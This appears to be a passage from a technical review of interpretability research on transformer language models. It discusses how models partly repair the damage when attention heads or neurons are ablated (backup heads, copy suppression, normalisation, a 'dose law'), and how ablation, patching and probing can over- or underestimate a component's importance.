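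Replacing the output of an entire attention layer is a drastic change, and both earlier experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead, and tested them on ordinary text from the data used for training. They defined self-repair on a given token as:

*self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect*

The experiments used resample ablation, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The substituted output rarely favours the correct token, so the head's direct effect usually drops to about zero. The table applies the equation to an imaginary head with a direct effect of 0.5, so ablating it changes the direct effect by −0.5.

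| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | The ablation also made later components work worse |
| −0.5 | 0 | The whole loss reaches the output |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Later changes restore part of the loss |
| 0 | 0.5 | Later changes restore all of it |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | The repair overshoots, and the model does better without the head |

The main experiment covered every head in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. The researchers also tested two smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B. A head usually has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they compared heads on the 2% of tokens where each had its largest direct effect. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit by a small but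 noticeable amount.

The results for individual tokens were much less orderly than the averages. In Pythia-410M, the researchers plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads. For two of the heads, the model clearly repaired the loss on average, but the amount ranged from almost no repair on some tokens to more than the head's original direct effect on others. Another head had large direct effects that bore no clear relation to the damage from ablating it, which suggests that the model repaired its loss almost completely. Estimates of a head's importance could therefore vary widely if they came from ablations on only a handful of prompts.

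Rushing and Nanda did not give a single figure for how much of a head's direct effect self-repair restores, partly because a few tokens with very small direct effects can dominate an average. Suppose a head has a direct effect of only 0.01 on some token, and ablating it raises the logit by 0.05. The equation gives a self-repair of 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect.

Ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also produced some self-repair. Attention and MLP run in parallel in each layer of this model, so no head or MLP comes after those heads, and only the final rescaling of the residual stream could have responded. Positive self-repair therefore does not prove that another component has taken over the ablated head's work.

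### What the direct effect misses

Both sets of measurements rely on direct effects, which suit components that directly raise or lower the answer's logit. Many components work mainly through later ones. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, for example, matter mainly because the name movers use their output to avoid the wrong name. Components that process earlier words in the prompt can't directly affect the next token, because their information has to pass through an attention head to reach the final position.

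When one early head takes over another's effect on later heads, the equation can't register this as positive self-repair, however complete the compensation is. Suppose an early head has no direct effect, but later heads depend on it for 2 units of the correct token's logit. If nothing compensates for its loss, the logit falls by 2 and the equation gives a self-repair of −2. If another early head makes up half the loss, the logit falls by 1 and the equation gives −1, which looks like milder damage. If the other head makes up all of it, the equation gives 0, the same as for a head that never did anything.

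This matters most in the early layers, where McGrath and colleagues found large total effects and almost no direct effects. The lack of measured self-repair there is not evidence that early components are irreplaceable. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results cover only direct effects. They also report an informal observation that previous-token heads, which pass information about each word to the position after it, do not seem to be repaired. The equation is least informative for these heads because they work mostly through later heads.

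The same limitation applies to the Hydra effect. When attention layer 20 grew stronger after layer 18 was ablated, it restored some of the answer's logit. It may also have restored information that later layers would normally have taken from layer 18, but measuring direct effects can't show whether it did. McGrath and colleagues note that settling this would take experiments with several ablations at once.

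Ahmad and colleagues argue that converting a component's output directly into logits becomes less reliable the further the component is from the end of the network. They think this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. They instead measured total effects in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral). The models had to judge whether statements were true or false.

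In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in these neurons by varying amounts. At each level, they replaced the value of a later unit (a neuron or a direction) with its value on the opposite statement and measured how much the verdict's margin changed. A unit compensates if it supports the verdict more, or opposes it less, as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 later units they tested, 52 compensated, 16 lost strength along with the main signal, and 13 showed no reliable response. The researchers argue that the 52 are counterweights that already opposed the signal in the intact model.

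This method can detect compensation that reaches the output through other components, but it has not yet shown what happens after damage to early layers. In Llama, the main neuron was in layer 18 of 32, and the counterweight that the researchers examined most closely was in layer 23. They also chose candidates by looking for units that directly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so they would probably have missed an early unit that supplied information for later units to interpret.

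### Self-repair in larger models

The three studies from 2022 to 2024 did not settle whether larger models repair themselves more or less than smaller ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the indirect object task and compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated heads that retrieve names from the text, starting with those that contributed most to the margin.

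The researchers adjusted the ablation in each model until it removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. Ablating the same number of heads in every model would have been misleading, because the top ten heads contributed from 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the model. They then measured how far the margin fell on 2,000 new prompts. The repair is the difference between the direct contribution removed and the fall in the margin, as in Rushing and Nanda's equation.

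| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 (a rise) | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 (a rise) | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 (a rise) | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models restored slightly more than they had lost, while the three larger ones restored less than half. Most of the drop occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and the two largest models restored almost the same share, so the results don't suggest a steady decline that would continue in larger models.

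The small models also reached similar results in different ways. In the model with 410 million parameters, about two thirds of the repair came from copy-suppression heads, counterweights much like the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. In the next two models, these heads hardly changed, and other attention heads supplied nearly all the repair.

In the model with 1 billion parameters, one backup head accounted for at least 90% of the increases in other heads' contributions. Gupta and colleagues held this head at its normal output during the ablation, which should have removed most of the repair, but the margin was still 0.13 above normal. When they also held the copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by 0.82, about as much as the ablation had removed. The copy-suppression heads apparently compensated when the backup head could not respond, although they did almost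 nothing when it could.

Backup heads are still active in the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, although the repair is weaker. The changes in the remaining attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, added up to a gain of only 0.07. But holding 34 of the responding heads at their normal outputs made the margin fall by a further 0.30. Some heads may have changed in helpful ways and others in harmful ways, so that their changes largely cancelled, but the researchers have not tested this.

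They also damaged heads without removing them, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers. Developers use this compression, called quantisation, to make models cheaper to run. The margin fell by 55% of the lost direct contribution in the smallest Pythia model and by 91% in the largest. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, this share rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. Larger models therefore repaired less after a second kind of damage and in a second family.

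This is good evidence that the large and small models in these families differ on this task, but weaker evidence that size causes the difference. Only one trained model of each size was tested, so some of the differences could be accidents of training. The Pythia models also all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Hydra study restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, more than twice the share restored by the Pythia model of nearly the same size. The two experiments used different tasks, model families and ablation methods, and one replaced whole attention layers while the other removed selected heads. Any of these differences could matter as much as the number of parameters.

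## Competing explanations of self-repair

When an ablation does less damage than expected, researchers who looked inside the forward pass have often found a simpler cause than another component taking over the lost work. The model magnifies the remaining signals, or later neurons and heads that opposed the ablated component's signal oppose it less once the signal is gone. A recent paper argues that a single law covers most of these responses. Backup heads, which add to the correct answer after an ablation, are harder to explain.

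### Rescaling the residual stream

Just before computing the logits, a transformer normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Late components often promote the same token, so their outputs partly point the same way, and removing one usually shrinks the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left.

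Rushing and Nanda work out the effect for a head in the last layer of a model in which no other component can respond:

*change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect*

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation reduces the head's direct effect from 0.5 to 0, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling has restored more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. If S were 5% larger than S′, which can happen after zero-ablating a last-layer head, the logit would rise by about 0.2, and the model would seem to do better without the head.

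The researchers measured how often the residual stream shrinks when a last-layer head in Pythia-160M is ablated. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the stream shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Across many layers of the models they tested, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens. They counted shares below zero as zero and shares above 100% as 100% when averaging, and they advise treating the result as a rough indication. It could mean that normalisation restored the whole loss on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

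Elsewhere, the paper describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and later changes restore 0.3, including 0.15 from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

Rescaling can't replace lost information. It multiplies the gap between any two tokens' logits by the same factor, so it can widen a gap that the remaining components still produce but can't create one. If one head were the only reason GPT-2 Small gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", ablating that head would remove the gap, however much the residual stream shrank.

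### Neurons that stop erasing a signal

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the leading token's logit less when an earlier layer that promotes that token is removed. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect, which they call anti-erasure, to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and identified the neuron whose change most increased the correct token's logit. On most of the tokens they examined, this neuron lowered the token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neuron's opposite effect.

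In Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The researchers chose such neurons after seeing which ones helped, so it is easy to overestimate how much these neurons explain. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. The most helpful neurons can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair, because other neurons undo part of their effect.

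The most helpful neurons also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. An experimenter who identified the neurons responsible for self-repair on one set of prompts might find different ones on another.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can oppose a signal too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what head 7 in layer 10, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, does on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

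The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most, and 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. When they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head's weights are also consistent with copy suppression. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most.

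Copy suppression causes self-repair when an experimenter ablates the source of the prediction. On the indirect object task, ablating the name movers weakens the prediction that the negative heads respond to, so those heads suppress the correct name less. McDougall and colleagues ablated all three name movers and measured the change in each later head's direct contribution to the margin. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change.

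Backup heads also contributed, but their attention changed in the opposite way. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, then attend to it more and copy it themselves once the name movers are missing. It isn't clear what triggers the change. When the researchers removed the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the correct name, most backup heads responded much as before, so something else in that output must affect where they attend.

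The 39% figure may not apply to other models, since the share supplied by copy-suppression heads varied widely among the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues compared.

### The dose law

An ordinary ablation compares a network with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later component switches on when a signal disappears or changes gradually as the signal weakens. To distinguish these possibilities, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in steps. They call the one or two main neurons in each model the core, and they use the dose, λ, to describe the core's position on a scale from +1 (normal) to −1 (reversed).

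A later unit's contribution, E, is how much it adds to the margin of the true/false verdict at a given dose, and is negative if the unit opposes the verdict. It roughly follows a straight line:

*E(λ) = own + γλ*

*Own* is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope, γ (gamma), measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. The researchers call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay, because it passes on the core's signal.

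One neuron in the Qwen model has an *own* of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The law predicts these contributions:

| Dose λ | State of the core | γλ | Predicted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −1.16 | −2.95 |
| +0.5 | Half its normal signal | −0.58 | −2.37 |
| 0 | No signal | 0 | −1.79 |
| −0.5 | Half reversed | +0.58 | −1.21 |
| −1 | Fully reversed | +1.16 | −0.63 |

The measured contributions at the two ends were about −2.9 and −0.5. In the intact model, the neuron opposes a verdict whose margin averages about 9.4. If the core loses its signal, the neuron opposes the verdict by 1.16 less, which offsets part of the damage. It never supports the verdict in this range of doses.

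*Own* is negative in the main example from each of the four models, so all four neurons still oppose the right verdict when the core's signal is gone. Those that eventually support it do so only after the experimenter reverses the core. The core then promotes the wrong verdict, so opposing it helps the right one.

### Testing the law

The researchers counted 68 of the 81 later units as following the law, 52 of them counterweights, because their slopes were reliably different from zero. A nonzero slope does not show that a response is linear, so they tested linearity by fitting lines to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1, then measuring the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines were typically off by 9% of a unit's range and explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model.

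The new doses lay between the old ones, so other smooth curves would also have predicted them well. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements was more accurate than using the fitted lines, so the responses curve slightly. At doses beyond −1 they level off and the law fails. The results are good evidence that these units respond gradually rather than suddenly, but not that the response is exactly linear.

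The weights partly predict the size of γ. A core neuron always adds to the residual stream along the same direction. The more closely this direction matches one that a later unit reads, the larger γ tends to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match does not predict γ's exact value or sign, and it does not capture any influence exerted by changing where heads attend. The match also correlated about as well with the unit's whole contribution in the intact model, so it may not be specific to the unit's response to the core.

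Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all with a negative γ. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The other negative name mover did not fit the law at first, because its response to the core came largely through the layer-10 head. When the researchers controlled that head too, the response became nearly linear.

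Apart from this small test, the evidence comes from one true/false task, and the researchers measured the verdict only at the position where the model gives its answer. They also chose only units that directly affect words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may not outnumber relays in the network as a whole.

### Ablations as uncontrolled doses

Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace the core's value with some other value, v, so each of them delivers a dose. If the core's value is *a* on the statement in question and *a′* on its opposite, and m is the midpoint between them, the dose is:

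*λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)*

Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. The experimenter's choice of ablation then has these effects:

- Zero ablation delivers a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles it.
- Mean ablation delivers a dose of 0 if the neuron's average is 2. For another pair with the values 2.6 and 2.4, the same average delivers −5 on the first statement, because the two values are so close together. In the real data, doses from mean ablation reached 5.1 in size.
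- Resample ablation delivers a dose near +1 if the substitute comes from a statement with the same verdict, so it removes almost nothing. If the substitute comes from a statement with the opposite verdict, the dose is near −1 and the signal reverses.

With these methods, the experimenter does not choose the dose, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. If the law holds, the same counterweight will therefore seem to compensate by different amounts. This might explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed, but Ahmad and colleagues have not tested it on Rushing and Nanda's data. A dose is also defined only for a pair of opposite prompts, and ordinary text does not come in such pairs.

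### Do the two estimates of normalisation conflict?

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to normalisation. The earlier estimate of 30% is a share of a different quantity, as the table shows, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The figure for copy suppression is a share of a third quantity, so it can't be added to either of them.

| Explanation | Figure | Share of what | Setting |
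|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | About 30% | An ablated head's direct effect | Several models, ordinary text |
| Normalisation | At most 4.5% | The change in one counterweight's contribution | Three models, true/false task |
| Copy suppression | 39% | The change in all later heads' contributions | GPT-2 Small, indirect object task |

Suppose an ablation makes S 2% larger than S′. The rescaling raises a correct token's logit of 15 by 0.3, which is large compared with the effect of a single head. It also changes a counterweight's contribution from −3 to −3.06, a tiny change that works against self-repair. Both papers' explanations could therefore be correct for the same network.

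The interventions also differ. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which tends to shrink the residual stream. In the audit, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's value with one from the opposite statement or pushed it further in that direction, and the stream sometimes grew. The 4.5% comes from the most extreme dose, far outside the natural range. They warn that their audit doesn't apply to interventions that delete a component, so the earlier estimate still holds for ordinary ablations.

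The dose law covers both anti-erasure and copy suppression, so it does not compete with them. A neuron that erases a signal and a head that suppresses a prediction both have a negative γ with respect to the component they oppose. The disagreement is over how much a single explanation can cover. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is unlikely to have one, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. The law leaves out the effect of normalisation in ordinary ablations. Its proponents acknowledge that it also would not describe a component that is unconnected to the core's signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation, and they have not ruled out that such components exist.

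### Does a release count as compensation?

Sometimes a remaining part had been counteracting the removed part and does so less after the removal, which reduces the removal's effect. This is compensation in the broad sense, but it doesn't show that the network has a second source for the answer.

Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit in each of two networks, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.6 because a second component changes its output. In the first network, the second component stops subtracting 0.4. In the second network, it is an inactive backup that begins to add 0.4. Ablating both components leaves the total drop at 0.6 in the first network but raises it to 1 in the second, because only the second network had another way to produce part of the answer.

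A negative γ does not distinguish these cases. One unit in the Mistral model has an *own* of +0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it contributes 0.22 to the verdict in the intact model and 0.30 when the core has no signal. It supports the verdict in both states, and more strongly without the core's signal, as a backup would, yet it is one of the 52 counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues would describe this as a standing opposition to the core that weakens. One could equally say that the unit contributes less while the core is active. Both descriptions fit the same equation, so choosing between them requires knowing how the unit works.

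The change in attention that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small's backup heads fits better with the idea that these heads hold back than with the idea that they oppose the answer. The dose experiments also suggest that attention is involved, because across the ten later heads, the size of γ tracked how well the name movers' output matched the weights that determine what each head looks for, but not how well it matched the weights for the information the head copies.

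### Why training would produce self-repair

In ordinary training, a model learns to predict text with all its components present. Dropout would directly train it to compensate for missing ones, but the Hydra study showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair in many heads of the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout.

Dropout may still strengthen some kinds of compensation. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in the Pythia models too, but it was weaker than in GPT-2 Small. The models also differ in other ways. For example, GPT-2, unlike Pythia, uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. To isolate the effect of dropout, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without it, which none of these studies did.

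Experiments with damaged inputs offer indirect evidence that a network can tolerate damage that was absent from its training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small transformer without MLPs only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers and tested its next prediction. The model was still right half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted. After further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corrupted. However, the remaining numbers in a damaged sequence still reveal the rule, and a model that loses a component may have no such spare information.

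Counterweights could also exist because they help the intact model, in which case self-repair would be a side effect. A model that is too confident that a word will recur incurs a large loss in training when a different word follows. McDougall and colleagues found that the copy-suppression head makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. The head may have developed for this reason, or to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily. Ahmad and colleagues found the same main counterweights in versions of their models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that training did not create them.

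This explains why components that oppose a prediction would exist, but not why backup heads would. Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces some of the error left in the current prediction. Several heads may then be able to correct the same error, and the first to do so leaves little for the others to correct. If that head is missing, the error remains and a later head can correct it.

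Two of their experiments support this hypothesis. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 Small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. In GPT-2 Medium, they added one head's output back into its own input, and the head then contributed less, as if its work were already done. The hypothesis works less well for steps that later components depend on, such as the work of the S-inhibition heads. A later head could repeat such a step, but the name movers that needed the result would already have run.

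## When an ablation misjudges a component

Even without self-repair, an ablation can underestimate a component's contribution, because another part could already do the same job or because the ablation left the information in place. It can also overestimate the contribution if the substituted value itself does harm or the ablation damages the model in general. Lesion studies are prone to both errors.

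### Redundancy without repair

Researchers often test a component by activation patching as well as by ablation. They run the model on one input, replace the component's output with its output on another input, and see whether the answer changes. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that patching and ablation measure different quantities in a network whose components add independently to a score.

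Suppose a network chooses between two answers by the sign of this score:

*score = −0.2 + a + b*

Two components supply the values a and b. Both values are 0.8 on input A, where a positive score is correct, and −0.4 on input B, where a negative score is correct. The table shows the score after different interventions, with changed decisions in bold. Because a and b are equal, intervening on b alone gives the same results as intervening on a alone.

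| Intervention | Score on input A | Score on input B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Give a its value from the other input | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| Set a to zero | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Set a and b to zero | **−0.2** | −0.2 |

Patching a changes the score by 1.2, the difference between its values on the two inputs. Setting a to zero changes the score by the size of its value on the current input, which is only 0.4 on B. Patching either component's value from A into B therefore flips B's decision, but ablating either one alone flips neither input's decision. Ablating both flips A's decision, so that decision requires at least one of them, although the single ablations might suggest that both are dispensable.

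On input A, b supplies 0.8 with or without a, which is enough to keep the decision the same after a is ablated, even though nothing in the network repairs the loss. The experimenter could also have detected a's contribution by recording the score as well as the decision, since ablating a lowers A's score from 1.4 to 0.6.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values in a list. Each prompt gave three keys with their values, then a key to look up, with a marker showing whether that key was plain or coded. The network had to decode a coded key before looking it up. Copying the first-layer MLP's output from a plain prompt into a coded one flipped the answer in 85% of cases. But when Khemais removed the relevant directions from the MLP's weights, the network still answered 57% of coded prompts correctly. In nearly all its errors, it looked up the coded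 key without decoding it.

The MLP was therefore less necessary than patching suggested, although failing on 43% of coded prompts is a substantial loss. Later layers could respond to the ablation, so this experiment, unlike the worked example, does not rule out self-repair.

### Removing a head and inserting it

In the example, moving a's value changes the score by 1.2 in either direction. In a transformer, the two directions can give very different results, because later components process a head's output together with everything else in the residual stream. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured both directions on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair had an ordinary prompt and one that named three different people, so that no repeated name indicated an answer.

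For one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, they inserted its output from the ordinary prompt into the run on the three-name prompt. The margin rose by 2.575. When they instead replaced its output in the ordinary run with its output from the three-name prompt, the margin fell by only 0.294. They call the difference between the two effects the interaction:

*effect of removal = effect of insertion + interaction*

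*0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281*

The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. This head ranks first among the model's 144 heads by insertion and 12th by removal.

Removal is the better test of immediate necessity because it shows what happens when a normally working model loses the head. Insertion shows that the head can supply a large margin even when the rest of the model has no answer, but it misses heads whose output is useful only when other heads are working on the same prompt. Nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information about it all rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one of them does by insertion.

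The choice matters less when the paired prompts are very similar. The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, but 0.15 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Medium.

### Information that survives the ablation

An ablation can also fail to remove its target. To find where a model stores some quantity, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the quantity from the model's activations. They then ablate the direction the probe uses. If accuracy barely changes, they conclude that the model does not need the quantity. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the ablated activations to check whether the quantity was still there.

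The experiments used small four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer recurrent design) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each kind four times on each of three tasks, making 60 networks:

- **Parity:** report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- **Permutations:** keep track of three items through a series of rearrangements.
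- **Brackets:** report how deeply the brackets are nested.

After Jiang ablated a single direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly from the second. The rest of the model fails if it uses the first copy and is unaffected if it uses the second. Since the layer still contains y in both cases, the size of the drop in performance doesn't show whether the model needs y.

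Ablating one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, but by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations. The large drop shows that the models immediately need that direction for the bracket task, but not that they need the information the probe decoded from it, because that information remained available elsewhere in the layer.

### Removing every direction a probe can use

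Jiang then used a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Train a probe and remove the direction it uses.
2. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too.
3. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance, or until the number of directions reaches a limit.

Jiang removed all these directions from the running model and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The measure was the share of above-chance accuracy that the model lost:

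*relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after removal) ÷ (normal accuracy − chance)*

The table gives averages for four of the fifteen combinations of task and model. Each layer had 128 dimensions.

| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
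| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

For parity and permutations, information that had looked unimportant when Jiang ablated one direction now seemed essential. In nine of the ten combinations on those tasks, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, while ablating random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

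The two Mamba-2 results support this conclusion best, because the new probes' accuracy had fallen almost to chance. In the LSTM, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy when the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions. By Jiang's argument, the LSTM's failure does not show that it needed the information, because much of it was still there. The same problem affects the larger pretrained models, where only 4 of 16 runs reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. Jiang treats their losses as lower bounds on the damage from complete removal, but some of the loss could come from disrupting how the models stored the information.

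In one Mamba network, by contrast, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate on parity after 23 directions were removed, yet the model still solved the task. The information may have survived in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Whether a component looks redundant can also depend on the unit of analysis. In the first layer of the bracket-counting transformer, all four heads had nearly identical attention patterns. Jiang infers that no single head was necessary, although he did not report ablating them one at a time. But removing 32 of the directions that held the nesting depth eliminated 82.9% of the model's above-chance accuracy, compared with 3.8% for random directions.

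### Harm from the substituted value

An ablation can exaggerate a component's importance because it has to replace the component's output with something. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", or inserting false information. Suppose a head passes later layers the information that a question is about Paris. Replacing its output with one from a question about Tokyo deletes "Paris" but also inserts "Tokyo". The model may answer as if the question were about Tokyo. If other components still indicate Paris, the contradiction may produce activations that never occurred in training.

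Replacing neurons' values with their average can also produce an abnormal state. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, a combination that no input produces.

Such abnormal states can be hard to notice from behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines three common methods for changing a model's activations. All three produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another, even though such methods can score highly on behavioural tests.

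Li and Janson's remedy, which they call optimal ablation, is to choose the constant that does the least damage:

*a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component always outputs a*

The loss compares the ablated model's output with the intact model's. The value a\* carries no information about the current input because it is the same for every input. No substitute chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than a\*. If zero ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must come from the zero's effect on later layers.

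In practice, the researchers start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of its loss under resample ablation. For a typical component, most of the damage measured with the other three methods therefore came from the value substituted for the component's output.

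Optimal ablation does not correct for self-repair or redundancy, so it can still make an important component look unnecessary. Like mean ablation, it tests only whether the model needs the information in the component's output that varies between inputs, not whether it needs the component at all.

### What harm from a substitute can reveal

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use the harm from false information as evidence about what a component carries. They compared the effects of two changes to a component's output at the position where the model gives its answer, setting it to zero and replacing it with the output from another prompt. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 Small ranks "Yahoo" first. When they replaced the first MLP's output with its output from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place, "Yahoo" fell to 95th.

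For this MLP, replacement had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing across 500 pairs of factual prompts, measured by the squared change in the answer's margin. Zero ablation ranked the MLP ninth among the model's 24 attention and MLP layers, while the researchers' method ranked it first.

The harm depended on what the replacement contained. In a separate set of prompts, the effect was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as being a citizen of a country). It fell to 0.081 when they shared the relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared the subject. The MLP's output therefore seems to give later layers mainly information about the relation.

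Li and Janson would count the extra damage from replacement as spoofing, which is compatible with Guo and colleagues' interpretation. False information can disrupt later layers only if they use the component's output. Layers that use the component may still work without it, and the smaller effect of zeroing suggests that they often do.

### General damage and matched controls

Even with a carefully chosen substitute, an ablation can damage a model too much to support a specific conclusion. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six language models to predict brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They then zeroed the 1% of parameters that mattered most across the three languages. The correlation between predicted and measured brain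 activity fell by 60.32%, and they concluded that these parameters are necessary for the match between model and brain.

In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the same ablation raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. This model's vocabulary has only about 150,000 tokens, so its predictions were far worse than random guessing. A model in that state would probably do badly on almost any measure.

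As a control, Cui and colleagues also ablated randomly chosen parameters. This can show that removing a random 1% of the parameters does less harm than removing the chosen 1%, but not that the chosen 1% has a specific role in predicting brain activity. Their language-specific ablations are more persuasive because they preserved the models' overall function and mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of the matching language.

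A control should match the ablation in everything else that might cause harm. Jiang matched the number of directions, which is essential because removing 100 random directions out of 128 can reduce a model's accuracy by more than half. For single directions, Jiang also chose random ones along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Ablating these removed at most 0.4% of above-chance accuracy, so the amount of variation removed does not explain the larger drops from ablating the probe's direction.

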